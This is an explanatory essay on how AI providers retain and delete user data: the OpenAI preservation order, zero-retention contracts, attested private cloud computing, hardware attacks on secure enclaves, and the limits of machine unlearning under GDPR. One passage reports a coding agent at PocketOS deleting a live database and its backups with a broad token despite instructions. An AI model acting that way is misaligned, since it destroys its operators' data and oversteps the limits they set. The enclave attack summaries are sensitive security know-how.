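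OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, on terms both sides agreed in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats sent from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to continue preserving data from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the plaintiffs had named, many of them apparently news sites.

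In an October update to Lightcap's statement, OpenAI said that it was still storing data from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could open it. The data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted then were still within their 30-day retention period when Wang signed the order.

Suppose the user with the doctor's letter deleted her chat in June 2025. After September, OpenAI no longer had to keep it for the court if she had sent it from Munich, but still had to if she had sent it from Chicago.

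### Twenty million chats

The plaintiffs also asked to read 120 million of the logged chats, from December 2022 to November 2024, and then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. All of these chats were older than the preservation order, so OpenAI had kept them under its normal policy.

OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample and offered instead to search it for chats that involved the plaintiffs' articles. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk when a protective order already restricted the use of the logs.

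In December 2025 OpenAI (2025) told Stein that disclosure on this scale could not be proportionate. On 5 January 2026 he upheld Wang's decision, writing that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

OpenAI used an AI tool to black out private details in the chats, but anonymising them proved difficult. In a later motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say the first version contained more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Names are easy to black out, but the research on pseudonymous accounts suggests that the rest of a long chat can also identify its author, so a tool that removes everything identifying may also remove the evidence.

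In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before it introduced a filter to block reproduction of protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

In July the News Plaintiffs asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, including more than a million of the 20 million in the sample, which it had to replace. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs when it could, and that it had a separate set of 78 million de-identified chats. OpenAI answered that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

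The case was still open in late 2026. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether training on the articles was fair use, which US copyright law permits. As of 25 November, OpenAI's own timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, listed no decision about sanctions.

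The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated a court order by deleting chats, as it had promised users it would. If they are wrong, OpenAI broke that promise by keeping the chats to comply with the order. Users could not tell from their accounts which had happened, and the judge had to rely on sworn statements from OpenAI's employees.

### The exceptions to zero

A zero data retention agreement might not protect customers from a broader order. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for file-sharing, to start keeping server data that had existed only in RAM, though it let the site mask users' IP addresses. Like the Australian tribunal in the Bunnings case, the court treated data in RAM as stored, even if it was held there only briefly.

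The contracts themselves also have exceptions, which vary by provider:

- **Abuse monitoring.** OpenAI normally keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for misuse. Zero data retention removes customers' text from those logs, but OpenAI still scans images for child sexual abuse material and can keep the ones it flags for human review.
- **Legal duties.** OpenAI's ordinary deletion periods apply "unless we are legally required to retain" the data.
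- **Caching.** A KV cache can outlast the answer by hours.
- **Features that need storage.** A provider can't offer saved conversations or searchable uploaded files without keeping them somewhere.
- **Connected tools.** If the model looks something up in another company's calendar or search engine, that company's terms apply to whatever it receives.

A zero-retention promise also covers only one company's records. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025) describes how Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, uses outside language models. Its software replaces names and account numbers with placeholders, sends the text to a provider such as OpenAI, and puts the details back into the answer. The provider has agreed to keep nothing, but Salesforce can save the original prompt, the masked prompt and the answer in the customer's own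 storage for as long as the customer chooses. The paper relies on the vendors' documents and includes no tests of its own.

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant to draft an email about her sick leave. OpenAI may erase the request immediately while her employer, the reader she has most reason to worry about, keeps a full copy.

A customer can at least monitor what leaves her own computer. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that does this for AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks. Several language models translate an agent's privacy policy into rules, and the tool checks the agent's data traffic against them while the agent runs. Many of the agents tested would have passed a US social security number to an outside service, which the tool can prevent. But it runs on the user's computer, so it can't detect whether a provider has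 erased the data it received.

### A server that the phone checks first

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is designed to fill that gap. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for the phone itself. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone asks for a list of available servers. It uses a single-use credential that doesn't reveal the user's identity, and an outside company relays the traffic so that Apple doesn't see her IP address.
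2. Each server provides an encryption key and a signed statement of which software it is running. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The phone looks up that software in a public log of the versions Apple has released for these servers. If the version isn't there, the phone won't use the server.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. The machines that pass the request along can't.
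5. One server decrypts the request, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and deletes the data. It has no permanent storage for them, because it creates a new encryption key for its disk at each restart and never saves the old one.
6. Apple's engineers can't log in to a running server to look around. Only preset measurements, such as error counts, can leave it.

The signed statement contains hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the software. Changing one character of the program changes its hash, so a server can't run altered software under the old hash. A security chip in the server signs the statement with a key that is designed never to leave the chip. Apple adds entries to the log but can't secretly change or remove old ones. It also publishes the software, so outside researchers can run it on a Mac, look for flaws and check that its hash matches the log. Apple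 pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

Attestation proves which software a server is running, but not that the software deletes anything. Someone has to study the code to establish that, because a program that accidentally left copies of prompts in memory would still pass the phone's check.

Apple's system still makes a secret change of policy much harder than a contract does. OpenAI could start keeping deleted chats without any change that a user's computer could detect. If a court ordered Apple to keep users' requests, Apple would have to install different software on its servers and add that software to the public log, because phones refuse to use servers running unlogged software. Researchers could then notice the change even if the court had forbidden Apple to announce it. Users do have to trust Apple in other ways, because it makes the chips, certifies their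 keys and writes the phone software that checks the servers.

### Google's and Meta's versions

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features such as suggestions on its Pixel phones. The models run on Google's own AI chips inside a protected environment, and the phone checks the servers by attestation before it sends data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system for Google and found some flaws, including one in the part that hides users' IP addresses. It still concluded that the design strongly limited the risk of exposure unless Google as a whole decided to expose the data. This conclusion is more reassuring to users who worry about rogue employees and outside hackers than to those who worry about Google itself.

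Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025. It can summarise unread messages or suggest replies. It runs on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips with built-in protection. An outside company keeps the log of approved software, so Meta can't rewrite the log alone.

AI processing poses a greater risk to WhatsApp than to most services, because WhatsApp promises end-to-end encryption, under which only the sender and the recipient can read a message. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) sets out when AI processing can be compatible with that promise. Under its criteria, companies should process messages on the user's own device where possible. If a message has to leave the device, no third party may be able to see or use it without breaking the encryption, and the company may use it only to fulfil that user's request. AI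 features should generally be off until users turn them on.

These conditions are stricter than a ban on storing messages. Knodel and colleagues explain that end-to-end encryption is meant to stop outsiders from learning anything about a message's content, even its first letter. A server would break this guarantee if it read a message, recorded only that the message mentioned an illness, and then deleted the text.

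Consent is also harder to get in a group chat. If one member asks for a summary, the server processes everyone's messages. Meta's features are optional. Members can also use a WhatsApp setting to stop others from using AI on a chat, but only if they know the setting exists.

### Breaking into secure hardware

Attestation also depends on the chip that signs the statement. In 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on secure hardware from Intel and AMD. In each, the attacker places a small device between the processor and a memory module. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for each of the other two.

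The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted text. An attacker who records the traffic can work out secrets from the repeated patterns. WireTap and TEE.fail both extracted the keys that sign attestation statements. Someone with such a key could pass off an ordinary computer as a secure server and read everything sent to it. TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's protected graphics chips, which relies on the processor beside them.

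All three attacks require someone to open the server, or to tamper with its memory before installation. A remote hacker can't do that, but a data-centre technician could. Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand such physical attacks, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. Customers therefore have to rely on guards, locks and staff checks.

That reply is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a provider it trusts. It is less satisfactory for a system that promises to protect users from the provider, because the provider has physical access to the servers. Flaws that can be exploited with software alone are easier to fix. For example, AMD issued updates for StackWarp, a flaw published in January 2026 that someone in control of the host machine could exploit without physical access.

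The 2025 attacks don't transfer directly to Apple's servers, whose memory is in the same package as the processor, leaving no socket for the kind of device those attacks used. Apple also inspects the machines before and after shipping. Because its system selects servers without knowing whose request it is, an attacker who broke into one server couldn't direct a chosen person's requests to it. The servers could still be broken into, but these protections make it hard to spy on a particular user, whereas an employee with access to an ordinary log might only need to search for that user's name.

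### What nobody can investigate afterwards

Deleting people's data protects them from its misuse, but it also removes evidence they may need. Suppose a bank uses a language model to refuse a loan, then erases the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. The applicant suspects that her religion counted against her. With the application, the bank's instructions and the exact version of the model, an investigator could test this by rerunning her case with only the sentence about religion changed. The investigator could not run this test if the bank had kept only the word "refused".

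AI agents need more extensive records because they act as well as answer. In a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, a coding agent reportedly found a password-like token with broad permissions and used it to delete a live database and its backups. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to argue that investigators need to know the state of the system at the time as well as what happened. That state includes the prompt, the documents the agent had retrieved, the model version, its memory, its tools and credentials, and any human approvals. The agent had reportedly been told to leave the live system alone, but nothing technical prevented it from acting. Only records of both the instructions and the permissions can show this.

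Leung and colleagues focus on insurance claims, where companies must prove exactly how a loss arose. Few complaints about a chatbot would require that much detail. Nearly everything on their list could also contain personal data.

Misuse is also harder to detect without records. A provider that keeps nothing can check each request as it arrives, but it can't notice that a customer asked for one harmless-looking part of a fraud scheme on Monday and another on Thursday.

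Deletion also affects access rights. The GDPR lets people ask an organisation for a copy of their data, but an organisation that has deleted everything can truthfully reply that it has none. Under the regulation's preamble, organisations should not keep personal data just to answer possible requests. But the EU's highest court limited this kind of reply in *Rijkeboer* (2009), a case about older legislation. A Dutch man asked Rotterdam's authorities who had received his data over the previous two years. They had deleted the list of recipients after one year but kept his basic data for much longer. The court held that this was not a fair balance unless keeping the list longer would have been an excessive burden.

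The same reasoning could apply to a company that keeps an AI system's conclusion but erases the record of how the system reached it. A person who can see only the note "high risk" in her file can't effectively dispute it.

### Keeping less, and keeping it elsewhere

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, those systems must log events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. For remote facial recognition, the minimum log includes the times of use, the watchlist, the images that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It doesn't include faces that matched nobody, so a match-and-delete system can comply while deleting nearly everything. If officers wrongly stopped someone, that person would have the log as evidence. Nobody could tell from the log how often the system missed people on the watchlist, but the police can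 measure that by testing it with volunteers.

Another option is to leave the record with whoever already has a good reason to hold it. The bank needs the loan application anyway, so the model provider can delete its copy without harming the applicant's case. Apple applies the same idea to individuals by letting an iPhone produce a report of the requests it has sent to Private Cloud Compute, which gives the user a record that Apple doesn't have. This works well when the person who might complain holds the record, but badly when the company she is complaining about holds it, as with the employee and her sick leave. In that case, the law would have to give her access to the record and punish the company for deleting it too early.

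A provider can also store a fingerprint of the conversation, called a hash, instead of the text. It calculates the hash from the prompt, the answer and a long random number, then gives the number to the user and keeps only the hash. If she later complains, she shows the text and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, someone could guess likely texts and test them, for example by hashing the same letter with five different illnesses. This can prove what the user and the model wrote only if the user kept her copy, and it doesn't help the provider look for misuse.

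To deal with misuse, providers can keep only the requests that an automated filter flags, in a separate store with few authorised readers and a fixed deletion date. Some innocent people's chats will be stored by mistake, and the filter may flag users who discuss abuse or self-harm more often than others.

Separate storage also has some support from the OpenAI case. The law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* concludes that, when evidence might be lost, "segregation beats destruction". This is sensible advice for a company facing a lawsuit, but it carries a risk for users because a court can order the company to hand over whatever it has kept. A future plaintiff could request much less from a store of flagged chats with a 30-day limit than from years of complete logs.

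## Removing a person's data from a trained model

Zero-retention promises cover copies of a prompt but can't undo training. Suppose the user with the doctor's letter had left her chatbot's training setting on, and the provider trained its next model on her chats. She now asks the provider to erase her data. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand this in many situations, such as when they withdraw consent.

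The provider can delete the chat and the copy in its training set, which keeps the letter out of future models. Removing the letter's influence from the current model is harder. Training adjusts billions of weights slightly after each batch of text, so any influence the letter had is mixed into the same numbers that hold everything else the model learned. Those weights last as long as the provider uses the model.

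A model seldom reproduces a text that appears only once in its training data, but repetition makes reproduction much more likely. Suppose someone had also posted the letter online and several websites had copied it, so that the model answers "multiple sclerosis" when a stranger asks about her by name.

### What the provider could do

The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the letter, which removes its influence if the provider finds every copy. Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours of GPU time to train. At an assumed $2 an hour, repeating that for one request would cost about $62 million. A provider could instead collect requests and leave all those texts out of its next model's training data, but the old model would stay in use until then. The next model could also still contain the diagnosis if the provider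 built it from the old weights or trained it on text that the old model generated.

In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA, a design that requires less computation. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers by a vote. To remove a letter, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation and gives the same guarantee. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, since 20 requests from random places in the data would affect about 13 of the 20 models. A bigger problem is that the models perform worse, because each learns from only 5% of the text.

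FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, avoids part of that problem. Each data owner starts from a shared public model and trains an extra module on its own documents. Whoever runs the combined model can leave a module out without retraining anything. A hospital could withdraw all its records this way, but it would have to retrain its module to remove one patient's records.

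Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the developer runs training in reverse on the text the model should forget, which makes the model less likely to produce it. Most methods also train on other text to protect the model's general abilities. This can take hours rather than months. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves much like one retrained without the data. Nobody has such a retrained version of a large commercial model for comparison, because the purpose of unlearning is to avoid paying for one. The developer can therefore test the model but can't guarantee that unlearning succeeded.

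The easiest option is to leave the weights alone and block the output. A filter could stop any answer that mentions the woman's name together with her illness, and the provider could switch it on the same day. But filters can block too much. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian politician whom it had once falsely described as a convicted criminal. The block also affected anyone else called Brian Hood. The provider must also keep some record about the person who asked it to erase her data, because the filter needs something to match against. And the filter would miss an answer that only implied her illness, as the emails about storing insulin do.

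### Forgotten names that came back

Researchers test unlearning by trying to reverse it. Yoon and colleagues used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a small Llama model that had learned the whole set and made it unlearn ten of the authors, until it no longer gave their names. They then trained it a little more on one of two harmless sets of questions. The first contained other questions about the ten authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about the names of different authors, worded almost the same as the forgotten questions.

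Training on the second set restored more of the forgotten names than training on the first under all three unlearning methods, although the second set contained nothing about the ten authors. In one test of gradient ascent, the first set restored none of the names, even though they appeared in its text, while the second restored them after a few training steps. With a method called SCRUB, the second set could restore the names completely.

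Further training could easily restore removed data by accident, because companies often adapt a model by training it on questions and answers in a fixed format. A clinic that trained a model to answer "What condition does this patient have?" about its own patients might also restore a stranger's removed diagnosis.

Yoon and colleagues also found that rewording the questions to be forgotten in many different ways before unlearning made the unlearning faster and the knowledge much harder to restore. It is less clear how far training on completely unrelated data can restore knowledge. In one of Yoon and colleagues' tests, on Harry Potter trivia, "lorem ipsum" filler text restored knowledge about as well as passages about Harry Potter. But *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tested other unlearning methods, reports that a few forgotten or related examples restored the knowledge fully and that irrelevant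 examples did not.

### Removing a fact and suppressing it

If a model has really lost a fact, training it on other facts shouldn't bring that fact back. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn 1,000 people's birthdays, then briefly retrains it on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200 with four-choice questions. One person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so the retraining can't teach the model the 200 answers. Guessing would get about 50 right, so a much higher score would suggest that the model had kept some of the birthdays.

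| Correct answers out of 200 | If unlearning removed the birthdays | If it only suppressed them |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 170 | 170 |
| After unlearning | 50 | 50 |
| After brief training on the other 800 | 50 | 150 |

Testing only the model's answers after unlearning would reveal no difference between the two columns. The last row shows that the model on the right still held most of the birthdays, since it recovered 150 of its original 170 correct answers (88%).

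These counts are invented, but Deeb and Roger (2024) used this kind of test on real models and also recovered 88% of the original accuracy, for facts learned in the models' main training. They warned that test results may look better than they should if the model learned the facts in a short extra round of training, as it does with TOFU's invented authors. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Cooper and colleagues urged policymakers to distinguish removal from suppression. Even removal doesn't guarantee that the information stays out of the model's output, because a model that had never seen the letter could still work out the diagnosis from a prompt with enough clues.

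*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, describes an attack so powerful that it can make a model produce facts it never learned. The attack's success is therefore no evidence that the model retained anything. The birthday test avoids this problem because the attacker never supplies the 200 answers. The survey still concludes that current unlearning methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it.

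A model can also infer a deleted fact from related facts it retains. Unlearning might remove the woman's multiple sclerosis diagnosis but leave the names of the drug she takes and the clinic she attends. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes mapping such connected facts as a network and unlearning a small set of them so that the target can no longer be inferred from the rest. In its experiments, this made the forgetting much deeper while keeping the model useful. However, the developer must first find the connections, which for a private person means investigating what other information about her the model contains.

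### Compressing the weights

People often compress a model so that it runs on a cheaper machine, for instance by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that this alone can undo unlearning. In one test, a model kept 13% of its original knowledge of some books after unlearning them. After compression it had about 89%, without any further training.

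*QUAIL* (2026) explains that compressing a model can undo unlearning because compression rounds the weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits allows 2⁴ = 16 steps. If the weights lie between −0.08 and 0.08, each step is 0.16 ÷ 16 = 0.01 wide. Suppose unlearning moved one weight from 0.0312 to 0.0297. Both values round to 0.03, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. With 8 bits, the steps are 0.000625 wide, and this change would survive. Large changes damage the model's other abilities, so developers have a reason to keep them small.

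Some later methods withstand compression better. *KUDA* (2026) describes one whose forgetting largely persisted when several models were compressed to 8 and 4 bits. The 4-bit versions lost some general ability, though that may be a normal effect of such heavy compression.

### Reading the activations

A model can give a wrong answer while its activations still contain the right one. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, asked unlearned models about a news story on Elton John's stag party, which took place in 2005. One model answered 2004. The researchers trained a probe on other forgotten questions and applied it to the model's activations three layers before the last one, and the probe produced "2005". It also produced "2005" for models unlearned with two other methods. The researchers found substantial leakage of this kind on three standard benchmarks, which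 is stronger evidence than a single year that could be a lucky guess.

They also proved that such a gap is possible. At the end of its computation, a model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. If the activations encode a fact in a way that raises every score equally, the fact doesn't affect the answer. As formulas:

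I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

S is the fact, R the activations, Z the next token and C the text so far. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. N and Var(μ) both describe how much the activations shift with the fact, τ² is random variation that blurs the shift, and ε is how unevenly the shift changes the scores. An unlearning method that only reduces ε to zero removes every trace of the fact from the output, but the activations still reveal as much as before because the first formula doesn't contain ε.

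Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, PARS, trains the model against probes at several layers at once, so it naturally does well against them. Retraining is a more independent test, and the gains there were uneven. After brief retraining on some of the forgotten news articles, the PARS model reproduced 61% less of the text word for word than a model treated with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist retraining. Its score on questions about the articles' contents was only 19% lower than the SAM model's.

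Most of these experiments concern books, news stories, invented authors or dangerous technical knowledge, which the models had learned well. A letter that appeared a few times in a huge training set may leave much less to recover. But the provider can't assume this when the model has already revealed a person's diagnosis to a stranger.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model's weights contain no personal data. It reasoned that the model stores statistical relations between fragments of words, and that these don't refer to any particular person. On this view, the woman could object to what the model outputs about her, but she couldn't demand that anything be erased from the weights or that the model be changed in any other way.

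The EDPB disagreed in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to extract the data. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators may even order the developer to delete it.

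Hamburg is right that nobody can look up a person in the weights. But text broken into fragments can still be readable, as anyone with the token list can read the tokens of the doctor's letter. In 2025 Cooper and other researchers found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, so a model can also memorise a letter. Whether it has memorised this one is a factual question, which is why the EDPB's approach is better.

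The unlearning experiments make the EDPB's test harder to apply because the likelihood of extraction depends on who has the weights. Anyone can download an open model and compress or retrain it on a rented machine, so a regulator should count those methods among the means reasonably likely to be used. Someone who can only query a closed model can't compress it or read its activations. A model could therefore pass the test while its weights are private and fail once the developer publishes them.

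Two court rulings from November 2025 differ on whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data, though both concern copyright rather than data protection. The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple prompts made them reproduce the lyrics, and that storing the lyrics in the weights was a form of copying. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of an image generator were not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store them. The rulings differ partly because the German court had evidence of the lyrics in the models' output. A data protection court that followed both would examine what the particular model outputs, much as the EDPB does.

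### The EU's proposed fallback

The Digital Omnibus would largely settle this dispute against Hamburg, because it proposes a duty to remove special category data from a model, which makes sense only if a model can contain such data. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, includes both that duty and the fallback of blocking outputs.

The fallback is an output rule, which lets the diagnosis stay in the weights indefinitely but restricts how it can be used in the model's outputs. The February draft limits the exception to sensitive data that a company doesn't need for its purpose. A company that trains a diagnostic model on patients' files needs that data, so it would require another legal basis, such as explicit consent.

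In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the idea of an exception for incidental leftovers but wanted its scope made clearer. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that it would weaken protection for sensitive data, including inferred data. Latvia told the Council of the EU that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. That is a fair point, since a company whose ordinary database is badly designed gets no exception when deletion is expensive.

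The provision was still a proposal in late 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's October position, though according to KIberblick, Germany's main complaint was about trade secrets. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the political camps in the European Parliament, where two committees share responsibility for the proposal, were still far apart in early October.

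The February draft allows the fallback when removal would take "disproportionate effort", while KIberblick describes the October version as applying when deletion isn't technically possible. Retraining is expensive but nearly always possible, so under a strict reading of the second condition, the fallback would almost never apply.

### What the unlearning evidence means for the fallback

Lawmakers have good reason to keep an output rule as a fallback. If they accepted only removal, the provider would have to spend millions on retraining or claim that an unlearning method had removed the diagnosis, and tests like those of Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that such claims are often wrong. The provider can block an output now, and an outsider can check the block by asking the model about the woman. The outsider has to vary the questions, because earlier studies cited by Yoon and colleagues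 extracted unlearned facts by rewording or translating a question.

Given the same evidence, the law shouldn't treat unlearning as removal without further proof. Unlearning takes little effort, so a company could hardly call the effort disproportionate. If a regulator accepted it as removal, the company would have met its duty and might see no need for an output filter, even though compression or later training could bring the diagnosis back. A sensible regulator would ask for results from relearning, compression and probe tests before accepting that the data had been removed, and would require the filter in the meantime.

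An output rule is weakest for open models. A filter on the provider's servers doesn't come with the downloaded weights, and people who download a model often compress it. The duty to keep the data from third parties might help, because publishing weights from which strangers can recover the diagnosis arguably makes the diagnosis available to third parties. On that reading, a company that knew about the problem couldn't release the model. Developers of open models would surely contest this.

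A company's duty to remove or block data also begins only when it identifies the data, so it has little reason to search. With the woman's request, the company would know where to look. The February draft does not change Article 17, so a court might still have to decide whether she can insist on erasure when the company offers only a filter.

### Keeping the facts outside the model

A hospital that wants an assistant to answer staff questions about patients could train a model on patient files, or keep the files in a database and let an existing model read the relevant one when a doctor asks. If a patient later has a right to erasure and the hospital used a database, it can delete her record so that the assistant can't read it for later answers. Copies in caches and logs still have to expire, but the hospital can find them and set a date. If the hospital trained a model on the files, it has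 to pay for retraining or rely on unlearning, which may fail when someone compresses the model.

The difficulty of removing data from a trained model is an argument for ephemeral processing. A model that uses a diagnosis only in context holds it in activations and a cache that the operator can destroy, while training puts it into weights that the operator needs for everything else the model does. A wrong diagnosis is also easier to correct, because the hospital only has to change one entry in its database.

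The argument is a reason to read a file briefly rather than train on it, but it doesn't show that the assistant should read the file at all. A database also can't replace everything that training offers. A model trained on thousands of files may learn how a disease usually develops, which it couldn't learn by reading one file at a time. A hospital that needs this could train a separate module on the files, as in FlexOlmo, and regularly retrain it without the files of patients who have asked to leave.
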